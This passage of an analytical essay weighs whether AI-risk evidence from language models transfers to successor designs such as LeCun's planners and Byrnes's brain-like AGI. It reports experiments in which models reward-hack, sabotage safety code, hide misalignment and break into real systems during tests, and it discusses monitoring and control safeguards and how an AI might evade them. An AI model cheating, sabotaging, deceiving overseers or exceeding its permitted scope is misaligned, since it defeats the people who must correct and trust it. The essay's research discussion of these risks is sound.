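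The dispute is about whether dangerous behavior would show up in weaker systems first. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI systems are about as hard to control as Microsoft is now, too powerful to switch off but nowhere near able to take over the world. They expect problems to appear during this period and developers to fix them, as happened with cars and planes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the decisive test to come only once a system is able to take over, when failure would leave no chance to try again.

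Tarsney's result partly supports both sides. If seeking power is useful mainly when near-total control is within reach, the absence of power-seeking in today's systems is weak evidence about later ones, as the theorists say. But if AI systems spend many years surrounded by strong rivals, the theory predicts little about what they will do during those years, and people will have that time to find and correct bad goals.

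## Discount the evidence from alignment research

Experiments on language models have made some people less worried about AI and others more worried. Both groups assume that the findings will also hold for AGI. If AGI turns out not to be a language model, both have learned less about it than they thought. Someone who calls language models a dead end but cites well-behaved chatbots as a reason for calm is relying on evidence about a technology they expect to be replaced.

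### Pope and Belrose's case for optimism

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Their main argument compares training an AI with raising a child. Parents can't see or edit what happens in a child's brain, so they rely on role models, rewards and punishments, and most children still grow up reasonably kind. Developers have far more control over a neural network, because they can read every weight and gradient descent can adjust any of them. If a network began to form a secret plan to kill people, the connections holding the plan would contribute nothing to its performance in training, so gradient descent would tend to repurpose them to improve that performance.

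Developers also control everything the network sees, and they can repeat a test as often as they like, resetting the network's memory each time. Pope and Belrose expected each generation of controllable AI to help control the next, even at very high levels of capability. But Pope also warned, in Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* (2024), that people could use AI for censorship, or to lock in today's values so that social progress stops.

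Steven Byrnes, who expects superintelligence to learn more like a brain, objected that the essay used the properties of current language models as evidence about all future AI. He asked Pope and Belrose to say clearly and repeatedly that they would disavow the essay if developers trained the most powerful future AI in a meaningfully different way. They could still hold that such AI is easy to control, but they would need a new argument for it. Byrnes asked for this because some people were already trying to build very different kinds of AI, and he thought they were reading the essay as confirmation that their work was nearly free of risk.

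He also showed where particular arguments would fail. A person can lie in bed, think about physics and work out something new, so controlling what a system sees gives limited control over it if it learns by thinking. A person can also keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, so at least one learning system, the brain, doesn't reliably erase plans it isn't using. Finally, a system that keeps learning after its release gradually becomes different from the system that developers tested.

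Belrose replied that the arguments didn't depend on AGI being anything like a language model. In Belrose's view, they hold as long as developers align a system by adjusting its insides directly, instead of only rewarding and punishing it from outside. Developers could also test continual learning by letting a system learn in many different environments and watching what happens. They could cut its reasoning short, restore an earlier version or make it explain itself in words.

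Belrose is right that the argument about gradient descent covers more than language models, since developers would also use gradient descent to train the world models that LeCun wants to build. But direct access to the weights helps only if developers know what to change. If they train a model toward a faulty measure, more precise control only makes the model fit that measure more closely.

The dispute about testing is harder to settle. One reader pointed out that somebody who had studied a person's mind for a year wouldn't have to start again each time that person read a newspaper. Byrnes agreed that a newspaper would probably do no harm, but thought the right question was whether a system's values could change over years. He expects companies to want AI that can learn almost any job, as a startup founder must, and such a system would never stop learning. Developers could test a year of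 learning, as Belrose suggests, but each test might take a long time, and no set of tests could include every job.

Byrnes's objection is therefore strongest against the essay's 1% estimate. Some of its reasoning may survive a change of technology, but an estimate that low requires nearly all of it to survive. (Byrnes thought 1% was too low even if control turned out to be technically easy, because some people wouldn't bother to use the solution.)

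### Alarming results from language models

In the most worrying experiments, a small fault in a model leads to a large one. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a language model ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early with a signal that every test had passed. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where the cheats worked.

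The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about hiding its goals. When the researchers gave it work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

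Another remedy worked much better. During training, the researchers added a line to the model's instructions that presented cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated almost whenever it could, but its misalignment on other tests fell by 75% to 90%.

The 12% doesn't measure how often commercial models sabotage code, because the researchers chose tasks with loopholes and told the model about them. The experiment does show that bad behavior can spread well beyond what a developer rewarded. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide this kind of misalignment instead of removing it, so it appears only when something in the context triggers it. A developer who tested a model only in ordinary conversations could then wrongly conclude that the remedy had worked.

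Other alarming results come from tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines what the company's model Claude Mythos 5 did when Britain's AI Security Institute asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general products. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

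Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

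How alarming these four cases are depends on what Claude believed. An agent that attacks a real company because it trusts a false statement about its surroundings has made a mistake, which is different from knowingly exceeding its permission. Anthropic took roughly this view in a letter to Congress, calling the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company later walked the letter back. The search of 481 million transcripts is reassuring, but less so than its size suggests, because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so Claude had little chance to do the same thing in them.

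### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI companies also publish overall judgments of how dangerous their models are. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's deployed models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Ten months later, Anthropic published a much longer report. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low".

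Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the new report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

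Their review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which covered the danger from AI that does AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

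For AGI, the reason METR gave in October matters more than the rating. The reason was that limited capability makes today's models safer. AGI by definition won't have the same limits, so this reason can't apply to it, even if it is a language model. Without that reason, METR's review offers little reassurance about future systems. The review doesn't show that they will be dangerous either, because a method can fail to rule out misalignment without having found any.

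Anthropic also has to assume that what it learns about one of its models applies to the next. Its *Risk Report* (2026) claims that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones, but lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The concern is much greater between Claude and a system that works differently than between two versions of Claude, which come from the same company and use broadly the same technology.

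### How much to discount the evidence

An example with illustrative numbers shows how doubt about transfer affects an estimate of risk. Suppose that before looking at any experiments, two people both think AGI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. One studies the reassuring evidence and concludes that the risk is 8% if that evidence applies to AGI. The other studies the alarming evidence and concludes that the risk is 40% if that evidence applies to AGI.

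They then become convinced that AGI won't be a language model, and give the evidence a one-in-four chance of transferring to whatever it is instead. If the evidence doesn't transfer, they have learned nothing about AGI and should go back to 20%. So each of them should now estimate

risk = (chance of transfer × risk if the evidence transfers) + (chance of no transfer × original risk)

| | Risk if the evidence transfers | Risk if it doesn't | New estimate |
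|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 8% | 20% | 0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 20% = 17% |
| Pessimist | 40% | 20% | 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 20% = 25% |

The same doubt more than doubles the optimist's estimate and cuts the pessimist's by more than a third. The gap between them shrinks from 32 percentage points to 8, because both have set aside most of the evidence that had led them to different estimates.

An optimist and a pessimist who adopt LeCun's or Marcus's doubts about language models therefore can't keep their estimates of 8% and 40%. The pessimist also can no longer treat each new report of a misbehaving chatbot as strong evidence about AGI. Both can still use their old figures for the case where a language model does become AGI, because the evidence needs less discounting there.

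Discounting the experiments moves people back toward the estimate they held before seeing them, which won't always be 20%. Someone who put the risk at 1% before any experiments and 0.5% after them will hardly change their mind. They disagree with a pessimist about theory, and evidence from chatbots would not have settled that disagreement.

Whether the evidence transfers also has less effect on the estimates of people who have weighed both kinds, because the two nearly cancel out. On these numbers, the reassuring evidence multiplies the odds of catastrophe by about 0.35 and the alarming evidence by about 2.7. Somebody who accepts both, and treats them as independent, ends up at about 19%, almost the same as if neither transferred.

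### Which findings transfer best

Applying a single one-in-four chance to all the evidence is crude, because some findings have much more to do with language than others. Thane Ruthenis thought the same limit kept language models safe and kept them from being AGI. In 2023 he claimed that current AI provides almost no data relevant to aligning AGI. He compared studying language models for this purpose to studying gorillas' brains to win arguments about moral philosophy with humans.

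Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought this was overstated. Greenblatt would have accepted the weaker claim that the absence of catastrophic misalignment in ordinary chatbots isn't much evidence about more powerful systems. But Greenblatt thought researchers could still get significant data from current AI, especially through careful experiments on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault to study it.

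Ruthenis conceded that the wording might not have been the most accurate and that he might have wanted a catchy title too much. He still held that the processes inside today's networks may lack the core of how an AGI would think, but he agreed that current training provides some data on how optimization pressure, rewards and the biases of gradient descent shape a system.

This suggests treating the effects of training separately from the character a model takes from human text. The effects of reward and selection should transfer fairly well to other kinds of AI, since even artificial evolution produced solutions that exploited loopholes in its tests. But a system that learns little from human text has no obvious way to acquire the character, so findings about it should transfer badly.

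In the reward hacking experiment, the model learned to cheat because cheating was rewarded, which could happen to almost any trained system. The spread from cheating to sabotage probably depends on human text, in which people who cheat often do other bad things too. A model that learns to cheat may therefore take on the rest of a cheater's character. This would explain why presenting cheating as acceptable helped so much, since cheating then no longer implied a bad character. A system that had never learned what people think of cheaters might cheat at every opportunity without sabotaging anything. It might also be dangerous for reasons that this experiment can't reveal.

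Reassuring findings divide in the same way. A chatbot's kindness and its grasp of what people mean come largely from training on human writing and the further training that follows, and Byrnes attributes much of language models' apparent niceness to imitation. But the finding that a little variety in training stopped an agent from ignoring the coin came from a network that had learned no language, so it should transfer better.

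Suppose findings about reward and training have a one-in-two chance of transferring, and findings about character only a one-in-ten chance. All four people in this table started at 20%.

| Main reason for the estimate | Risk if the evidence transfers | Chance of transfer | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training gives developers fine control | 8% | 1 in 2 | 14% |
| Chatbots are kind and understand people | 8% | 1 in 10 | 19% |
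| Systems cheat to earn rewards | 40% | 1 in 2 | 30% |
| Chatbots threaten and blackmail people in tests | 40% | 1 in 10 | 22% |

These chances are guesses. They should be higher if the successor is a world model trained by gradient descent than if it learns in a completely new way. Anyone who finds them unreasonable can substitute their own. But people who rely on how chatbots talk, whether they find it charming or frightening, have to discount their evidence the most.

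### Losing safeguards is different from losing evidence

Alignment research also produces safeguards, such as monitoring systems and methods for looking inside a network. If a working safeguard doesn't apply to a new system, the risk can only go up unless that system comes with something better, whereas losing evidence can move an estimate of the risk in either direction.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. Part of the plan borrows from computer security. It treats an AI system as an insider that nobody should fully trust, limits what the system can reach and monitors what it does. These measures don't require knowing how the system works internally, so they should transfer well to other kinds of AI, although a more capable system might find a way around them.

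Another part of the plan is "amplified oversight", which uses AI to help people judge whether an AI system's actions are good or bad. A monitor that uses little compute screens everything and passes the most suspicious cases to a slower, more careful check. Language models could do some of this work even if they never become AGI. By contrast, monitoring a system's written reasoning works only if the system reasons in writing, and methods for interpreting one kind of network might take years to adapt to another.

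The original 20% assumed that developers would have safeguards about as good as today's. Suppose losing some of them would raise that figure to 25% on a path where the evidence doesn't transfer. With a one-in-four chance of transfer, the optimist's estimate becomes 0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 25%, or about 21%, and the pessimist's becomes about 29%. The optimist would then be more worried than before seeing any evidence. The extra five points are another guess, but any such increase raises both estimates.

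### What Google DeepMind assumes about future AI

Google DeepMind's plan assumes that the "current paradigm" will continue, and it defines that paradigm very broadly. Progress within the paradigm comes from more computing power, more data, and better algorithms for turning these into abilities through learning and search. The definition covers language models, the agents that developers build from them, and game-playing systems that combine reinforcement learning with search. It excludes, for example, systems that hardly learn at all and digital copies of human minds.

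So the assumption covers nearly all of machine learning, and most critics of language models haven't rejected it. LeCun's world models and the brain-like learner that Byrnes expects would both still belong to the current paradigm under this definition.

Shah and colleagues consider two ways in which the assumption could be wrong. If progress stalls before AI becomes dangerous, they say the plan would fail "relatively gracefully", because much of the need for it would disappear too. If a new paradigm replaces the current one, they say many of the plans would no longer be appropriate and Google DeepMind would have to "fundamentally reconsider" its approach. Someone who decides that today's methods won't produce AGI therefore has reason to worry less if progress stalls, but if a new paradigm takes over, the danger may still arrive and part of the preparation for it will be lost.

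The broad definition doesn't guarantee that the plan would work for every system it covers. The plan focuses on abilities that models acquire through gradient descent and leaves "goal drift" for future work. A system's goals might drift if it could reason its way to new concepts and change how it understood the world. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that strong learning of this kind could invalidate safety measures that rely on training. They set the problem aside because current models seemed much too weak at such learning, and because making them strong enough might take a significant change in design.

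Byrnes expects that change, so the successor he describes could fit Google DeepMind's definition of the current paradigm and still have the problem that the plan postpones. The plan also assumes approximate continuity, meaning that abilities won't jump suddenly when computing power and research effort grow gradually. If that holds, developers could test and correct their safeguards on each slightly stronger system. If a new method instead produced a large jump, they might have to rely on safeguards tested only on much weaker systems of a different kind.

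## Examine a successor expected to be more dangerous

Steven Byrnes, the physicist who expects superintelligence to learn more like a brain, thinks language models will not scale to superintelligence, "not soon, not ever". But when an interviewer pressed him in early 2026 for the chance of doom from AI, he picked 90%, with caveats about how to interpret it.

He gave his reasons in two essays in June 2025. *Foom & Doom 1* is about how suddenly the successor to language models would arrive, and *Foom & Doom 2* is about why it would be dangerous. He thinks today's chatbots seem fairly nice because of how they learn, and that whatever replaces them will learn differently.

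### What brain-like AGI would be

Byrnes calls the successor "brain-like AGI". He doesn't mean a digital copy of somebody's brain, or necessarily a machine with human desires. He means AI that uses the same learning tricks that let people invent science and start companies. Nobody has worked out those tricks, but he expects them to belong to a known family called actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. A system of this kind has four main parts:

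- A world model, like the ones LeCun wants to build, predicts the results of actions.
- A reward function, which programmers write, scores what actually happens.
- A critic learns from experience to predict how much reward a situation will lead to.
- An actor proposes plans, and the system carries out the ones the critic rates highly.

Google DeepMind's MuZero, which mastered chess and Go, is an early system related to brain-like AGI. Byrnes thinks such an AGI would have more in common with MuZero than with a chatbot on safety, although it would also keep changing its weights as it worked.

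He cites the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as evidence that such an algorithm exists. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, which he thinks all run roughly the same learning algorithm. The brain's design is simple enough to fit in our genome, and it evolved for life on the African savannah, yet people used their brains to invent farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack.

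The brain proves that some physical system can do all this, but not that the core is simple. Ryan Greenblatt replied that the brain seems far more complex than a language model. Another reader, who had modeled a different part of the brain, thought the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, so AGI might be a language model with extra parts. Byrnes doubts this because engineers already know about the brain's other tricks and use them where they help.

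### Without imitation, goals come only from reward

An AI system that builds a successful company over several years must have some way of finding the right actions, since random ones would almost never work. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, from February 2026, Byrnes argues that there are only two ways in practice. The system can do what skilled people would do in its place, or it can search for actions that achieve its goals, which he calls consequentialism.

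Imitation brings some human decency along with the ability. When a language model in pretraining sees that the next word is "sorry", it becomes more likely to write "sorry" in that situation. Byrnes calls this the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior". Most people aren't ruthless, so a system that copies them mostly isn't either. (It can still go wrong in human ways. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened people in 2023, and Byrnes says it had learned only by imitation.)

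Byrnes argues that brains don't work like this. If you see Ahmed stand in a queue and come away with an ice cream, you learn how to get one, but you have a reason to join the queue only if you already like ice cream. People do copy those they admire and feel sorry for someone who looks sad, but Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which are part of the brain's reward function. A system without such drives would learn about people the way a hunter learns about deer, and learning more would not make it care about them.

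Brain-like AGI would therefore want whatever its reward function trained it to want, and Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to write a safe reward function. If the programmers reward the AGI for making people happy, it could score well by forcibly drugging them. If the programmers punish lying, they can punish only the lies they catch, so the AGI may learn to avoid getting caught.

One obvious fix is to train a second network to recognize good behavior and use its ratings as the reward. Companies do something similar with chatbots, but they limit the optimization by penalizing the chatbot for drifting too far from the pretrained model. If they optimize much harder, the chatbot produces nonsense that the second network happens to rate highly, such as the word "bean" repeated many times. That failure is harmless because the chatbot's ability came from pretraining and the extra optimization only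 made it worse. Brain-like AGI would get its ability from optimizing the reward, so its developers would have to optimize hard, and the system that found the loophole would be a capable planner.

Even a good reward function might not be enough, because the system uses the critic to choose plans, and the critic can misjudge an untried plan. Normally the reward soon corrects the critic. But if the system plans to edit the reward function or copy itself onto other computers, the correction comes too late.

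Humans complicate this argument because, by Byrnes's own account, they learn from reward and plan for results, yet most are kind to their friends. He thinks this kindness comes from the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code in the genome, and he is trying to find out what they are. So he forecasts ruthlessness if developers build the system before anybody solves this problem, but he doesn't claim that every reinforcement learner has to be ruthless.

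Byrnes is also less pessimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky. He thinks evolution could shape human behavior only through drives such as hunger, while programmers will write the drives themselves. He also thinks a superintelligence could care about how it acts as well as what it achieves, like a person who sincerely wants to be a good friend.

### More reinforcement learning could spoil language models too

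*Foom & Doom 2* uses three pie charts to show how a language model's behavior changes during training. This table describes the charts.

| Stage of training | Nice behavior that stays nice | Nice behavior that lasts until betrayal would pay | Incoherent or unpleasant behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on human text | Larger than the next slice | Small | Large |
| Training on human ratings | Grows | Grows in proportion | Mostly disappears |
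| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Shrinks | Grows | Shrinks |

People who rate a model's answers can't tell the first two kinds of behavior apart, because they look the same until the model has a chance to betray someone. Ratings therefore leave the balance between them unchanged. Checkable tasks reward success by any means, which Byrnes expects to favor the second kind. The charts sketch his opinion and are not measurements. He based the last one partly on reports from heavy users that the reasoning models of 2025 lied and cheated more than earlier models.

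He describes this as an exchange rate at which developers trade a model's trustworthiness for competence. They can improve the rate, for example by fixing tasks that a model can pass by cheating, but he doesn't know whether they can ever gain competence without losing any trustworthiness.

In July 2026, in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, Byrnes argued that imitation still provides most of a language model's ability. He illustrated this with made-up numbers. Suppose an untrained network has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of solving a hard problem, pretraining raises the chance to 1 in 1,000, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. If each doubling of the chance counts as one "bit of selection", the contributions are

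pretraining: log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322 bits

reinforcement learning: log₂(0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 10 bits

As evidence, he cites an experiment in which models trained without this kind of reinforcement learning could, given about 1,000 tries, usually solve the same problems as models trained with it. He warns that the models were old and that another paper reports the opposite. He also points out that models' written reasoning is still mostly readable, although reinforcement learning does little to keep it that way.

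A reader objected that some bits matter far more than others. A model uses many bits to remember which pastry a bakery is known for, but a few might be enough to change its goals. Byrnes largely agreed, so we can't use his calculation to judge how safe a model is. The calculation does support his warning about the future. If a small amount of reinforcement learning already makes models cheat noticeably, much more of it could be a serious problem.

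The cheating rates Gray Swan measured only partly fit this warning. Leading companies all use a lot of reinforcement learning, but the rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%, so if there is an exchange rate, some developers get a much better one than others. However, a model that behaved well only until betrayal benefited it might also do well on a test like this.

Byrnes doesn't think we would be safer if developers built AGI from language models. He thinks AGI can't be built that way. If it can, he expects developers would do it by adding more reinforcement learning and letting the models keep learning, which would remove what makes today's models fairly safe. The resulting AGI might invent the more dangerous kind anyway.

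He supports this with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To build new sciences from nothing, as people did, they would need a way to decide which ideas to keep. Mistakes would pile up if they kept whatever seemed right, but if they kept whatever got results, those choices would eventually outweigh everything they had learned from people.

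A commenter replied that people also choose ideas by results without becoming ruthless, so a model that imitated human learning well enough might stay decent. Byrnes doubts that a model could imitate human learning that well. He says a model trained on the diaries of 1,000 people who spent a month studying a branch of mathematics would learn the subject and the usual mistakes, but not how to learn a completely different subject in the same way. This is a guess, since nobody has run the experiment at anything like that scale, and his claim that every route to superintelligence leads to ruthlessness depends on it.

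### From toy program to superintelligence within two years

Byrnes also expects an extremely fast takeoff, meaning the passage from AI that is useful to AI that far exceeds people. *Foom & Doom 1* gives these guesses:

| Question | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| How much computing power would it take to train human-level AI? | About one consumer graphics card |
| How much research separates an AI method that seems irrelevant from superintelligence? | 0 to 30 person-years |
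| How long would that research take? | 0 to 2 years |
| When will AGI arrive? | "Probably" 5 to 25 years from June 2025 |

Byrnes bases the first guess on his views about what the brain computes and doesn't defend it in the essay. The guess is roughly 2 × 10²² operations, about a thousandth of the 2 × 10²⁵ that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. A reader estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations cost about $200,000 in 2025. At that price, training Byrnes's system would cost about $13,000. He expects researchers to use more than one graphics card in practice and to finish a training run in a couple of weeks.

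His second guess is more surprising, since the forecast *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years of research for the same gap. He argues that language models became useful early because they could copy what people already knew, but that they have difficulty going beyond it. Brain-like AGI would have to work everything out for itself, like AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. It would look useless next to a chatbot until it understood nearly as much as people do. By then, the same learning process should take it further, and its developers could make it bigger, run it faster and copy it.

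Byrnes argues that takeoff would be slow only if an early system could be impressive while still lacking something that took years to add. He can't think what that would be. If researchers did get stuck, they could look for hints in some 100,000 neuroscience papers. His argument doesn't depend on AI improving itself, although he thinks that could shorten takeoff further.

### Regulation, testing and warning

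If training needs only a few chips, tens of thousands of people could build superintelligence once the method is known. Governments could watch every large data center and still miss it. Byrnes thinks the dangerous work today is done by researchers publishing small experiments, which would be almost impossible to regulate. He also worries that campaigns against language models help these researchers, who can say they don't like language models either and present their own work as the safe alternative.

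Testing would be harder too, because a system that never stops learning might fail a test of some dangerous skill and then learn it the following week. It would also be hard for a weaker AI to supervise the system by checking one decision in every thousand. If the system had spent six months building a company, the supervisor wouldn't have the background to judge whether a single decision was sensible.

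Byrnes expects little warning, because the developers would probably still be experimenting when the system became superintelligent. Nobody would have used a weaker version at work, so there would be no early accidents to learn from. The new AI couldn't help much with alignment research, since by the time it was good enough to help, building superintelligence would be easier than that research. A group with a secret method and a large lead could slow down to run tests, but he thinks that would gain months at best. He therefore wants researchers to use what we already know about brains to work on alignment and safe testing now, while the successor still looks irrelevant.

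### Why nobody has found it already

A common objection is that companies would already have found a method this powerful and profitable. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier are rare, but gives a few examples, including wheels on suitcases. He also pointed out in 2025 that the Riemann hypothesis was still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, and that its proof might turn out to be simple.

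Levent Alpöge has since proved it with Claude's help. The problem had been open since 1859, so the proof supports Byrnes by showing that decades of failure don't mean an answer is out of reach. But it also counts against his prediction that language models would contribute to the next kind of AI only as ordinary research tools, like Google. If they can help with learning algorithms as much as they helped with this proof, the successor may come sooner than he expects, and it would be more likely to come from a big AI company than from a small group nobody is watching.

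Other people object that the successor would be just another kind of machine learning. Byrnes agrees, but disputes the "just", since MuZero and a chatbot are both machine learning and get their goals in completely different ways. He could accept the forecast in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that AGI will probably use deep learning and still be just as worried. Greenblatt expects many safety methods to carry over, including training on human ratings, looking inside networks and controlling systems that nobody fully trusts. Byrnes's argument about gentle pressure is a good reason to doubt that training on human ratings will carry over. It is much less of a problem for control, because restrictions on a system work the same way however the system learned. But developers would need time to adapt these methods, so the speed of takeoff matters a lot.

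### New methods usually start weak

Greenblatt mainly objects that a weaker version of the new method would come first. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone would use a far larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. Developers would also combine the new method with imitation or language models to get useful results sooner. He notes that programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. He estimates that even AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times more computing to go from a skilled human level to far beyond the best player.

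Another reader made a similar argument from evolution, which keeps a change only if it helps right away. If the brain depends on, say, 20 separate innovations, an AI system with only the first few should already be somewhat useful, and finding the rest could take years.

Byrnes replied that early versions will certainly exist, but nobody will be impressed by them because language models will do the same things better. He also thinks adding imitation would hold the new method back, just as a person would learn less by automatically repeating what someone said instead of asking what they meant. Greenblatt answered that developers could find some way to use human data even if the brain doesn't work like that.

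The history of Go gives both Greenblatt and Byrnes some support. The first AlphaGo started by imitating human games, as Greenblatt would predict, because that was the quickest way to a strong program. Later versions did better without any human games, which is closer to what Byrnes expects. But by then the public had watched AlphaGo beat a world champion, so people did have a warning.

A reader who had worked for years in a lab that models the cortex hoped that brain-like systems would learn badly at first, so that people could watch them improve and take the danger seriously while they could still control them. Byrnes replied that researchers have been working on clumsy brain-like systems for decades. He expects that by the time one does something important that language models can't, it will be almost superintelligent.

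Greenblatt put the chance of the most extreme scenario at about 3%. In that scenario, a small team with fewer than 32 leading chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. Byrnes's claim allows up to two years, so the 3% isn't a direct estimate of it. Greenblatt gave about a 10% chance to a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research. He thought people in AI safety somewhat underrated that possibility.

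### Which premises lead to 90%

Byrnes's argument depends mainly on three premises: that superintelligence will get its abilities from reward and planning instead of imitation, that nobody will know how to write a safe reward function in time, and that takeoff will be too fast for people to notice and correct mistakes. A reader could agree with him completely about language models and still reject the second or third premise.

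The third can change the risk estimate a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that the first two are true, and that the risk is 95% if takeoff lasts less than two years but 40% if it lasts longer, because people would have time to fix some of the problems. Somebody who is 90% sure of a fast takeoff should then estimate the risk at about 90% (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40%), while somebody who gives a fast takeoff only a 20% chance should estimate it at 51%. That is still very high, so a slower takeoff alone would not make Byrnes's successor safe.

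The risk by 2040 is also well below 90%, even on his view. His estimate that AGI is 5 to 25 years away covers 2030 to 2050. If we spread the probability evenly over that period, about half of it falls after 2040.

Different evidence would count against each premise. The first would look weaker if a language model kept updating its weights through months of unfamiliar work, became much more capable, and stayed as decent as it was at the start. The second would look weaker if researchers trained a capable agent without any human text and it still treated people well when it could gain by cheating and had no reason to expect to be caught. The third would look weaker if brain-like systems spent several years doing valuable work that language models couldn't do, while remaining well below human experts. A few useful robots would not count against the third premise, since Byrnes allows that an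 early version might make money in robotics.

The third premise is the hardest to test in advance. Byrnes expects the successor to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes superintelligent, but it would also look unimpressive now if it were a century away or going to improve slowly. The weakness of today's brain-like systems is therefore no evidence for a fast takeoff. His case for a fast takeoff rests on comparisons with the brain and AlphaZero, so it deserves less confidence than his argument about imitation, which researchers can test on each new generation of language models.

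## Examine successors proposed as safer

Byrnes expects a dangerous successor to language models because nobody knows how to give it safe goals. Other researchers have proposed designs they think would be safe because of how they work. If one of these became the first AGI, the risk on that path might be far below Byrnes's estimate. To judge such a proposal, we need to know where the system's goals would come from, what would make it safe, whether anyone has shown that this works in a powerful system, and whether a less careful builder could leave out the part that makes it safe.

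### LeCun's planner minimizes a cost

LeCun set out his alternative in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the design has six modules. In slides for a July 2023 talk, LeCun (2023) called it "objective-driven AI" and described what each module does. Perception estimates the world's current state, and a world model predicts future states. A cost module computes the system's "discomfort" in each state, and an actor searches for actions that minimize it. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task.

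Suppose f is the world model and C is the cost. Starting from the current state s₀, the actor chooses the actions a₁, …, aₙ that minimize

C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₙ), where each sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

The system's basic goals come from the "intrinsic cost", which its designers hard-wire so that training can't change it. A critic learns to predict this cost further into the future. Byrnes's brain-like AGI has nearly the same parts, but it maximizes a reward instead of minimizing a cost.

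The guardrails would be terms in the cost. For example, the 2022 paper suggests making the cost high when a robot wields dangerous tools and low when it perceives joy in people nearby. In a February 2025 talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said such systems would be "controllable and safe by design", while language models depend on fine-tuning, or further training. In April 2026, when he was executive chairman of AMI Labs, he said at Brown University that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous".

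A language model learns in training to refuse some requests, but users often find wordings that get around its refusals. A planner that checked every plan against the same fixed cost function would be harder to manipulate this way. It could also avoid accidents that a system without foresight would have.

But the check is only as good as the predictions it uses. Suppose a kitchen robot picks the plan with the lowest penalty, which is 10 if it makes no dinner, plus 1,000 times the predicted chance that it injures someone. A quick plan with a 5% chance of injury gets a penalty of 50, a careful plan with a 0.1% chance gets 1, and doing nothing gets 10, so the robot rightly chooses the careful plan. But if there is also a strange plan with a 50% chance of injury, and the world model wrongly predicts no chance, that plan gets a penalty of 0 and the robot chooses it. A more powerful planner considers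 more plans, so it is more likely to come across a mistake like this.

LeCun's planner also pursues goals more directly than a text predictor does. It chooses actions by how well their predicted results serve an objective, which is what Carlsmith means by agentic planning, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether a language model has goals. If LeCun is right about what comes next, the claim that language models have no real goals will no longer be a reason to feel safe.

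### Byrnes's objection to the guardrails

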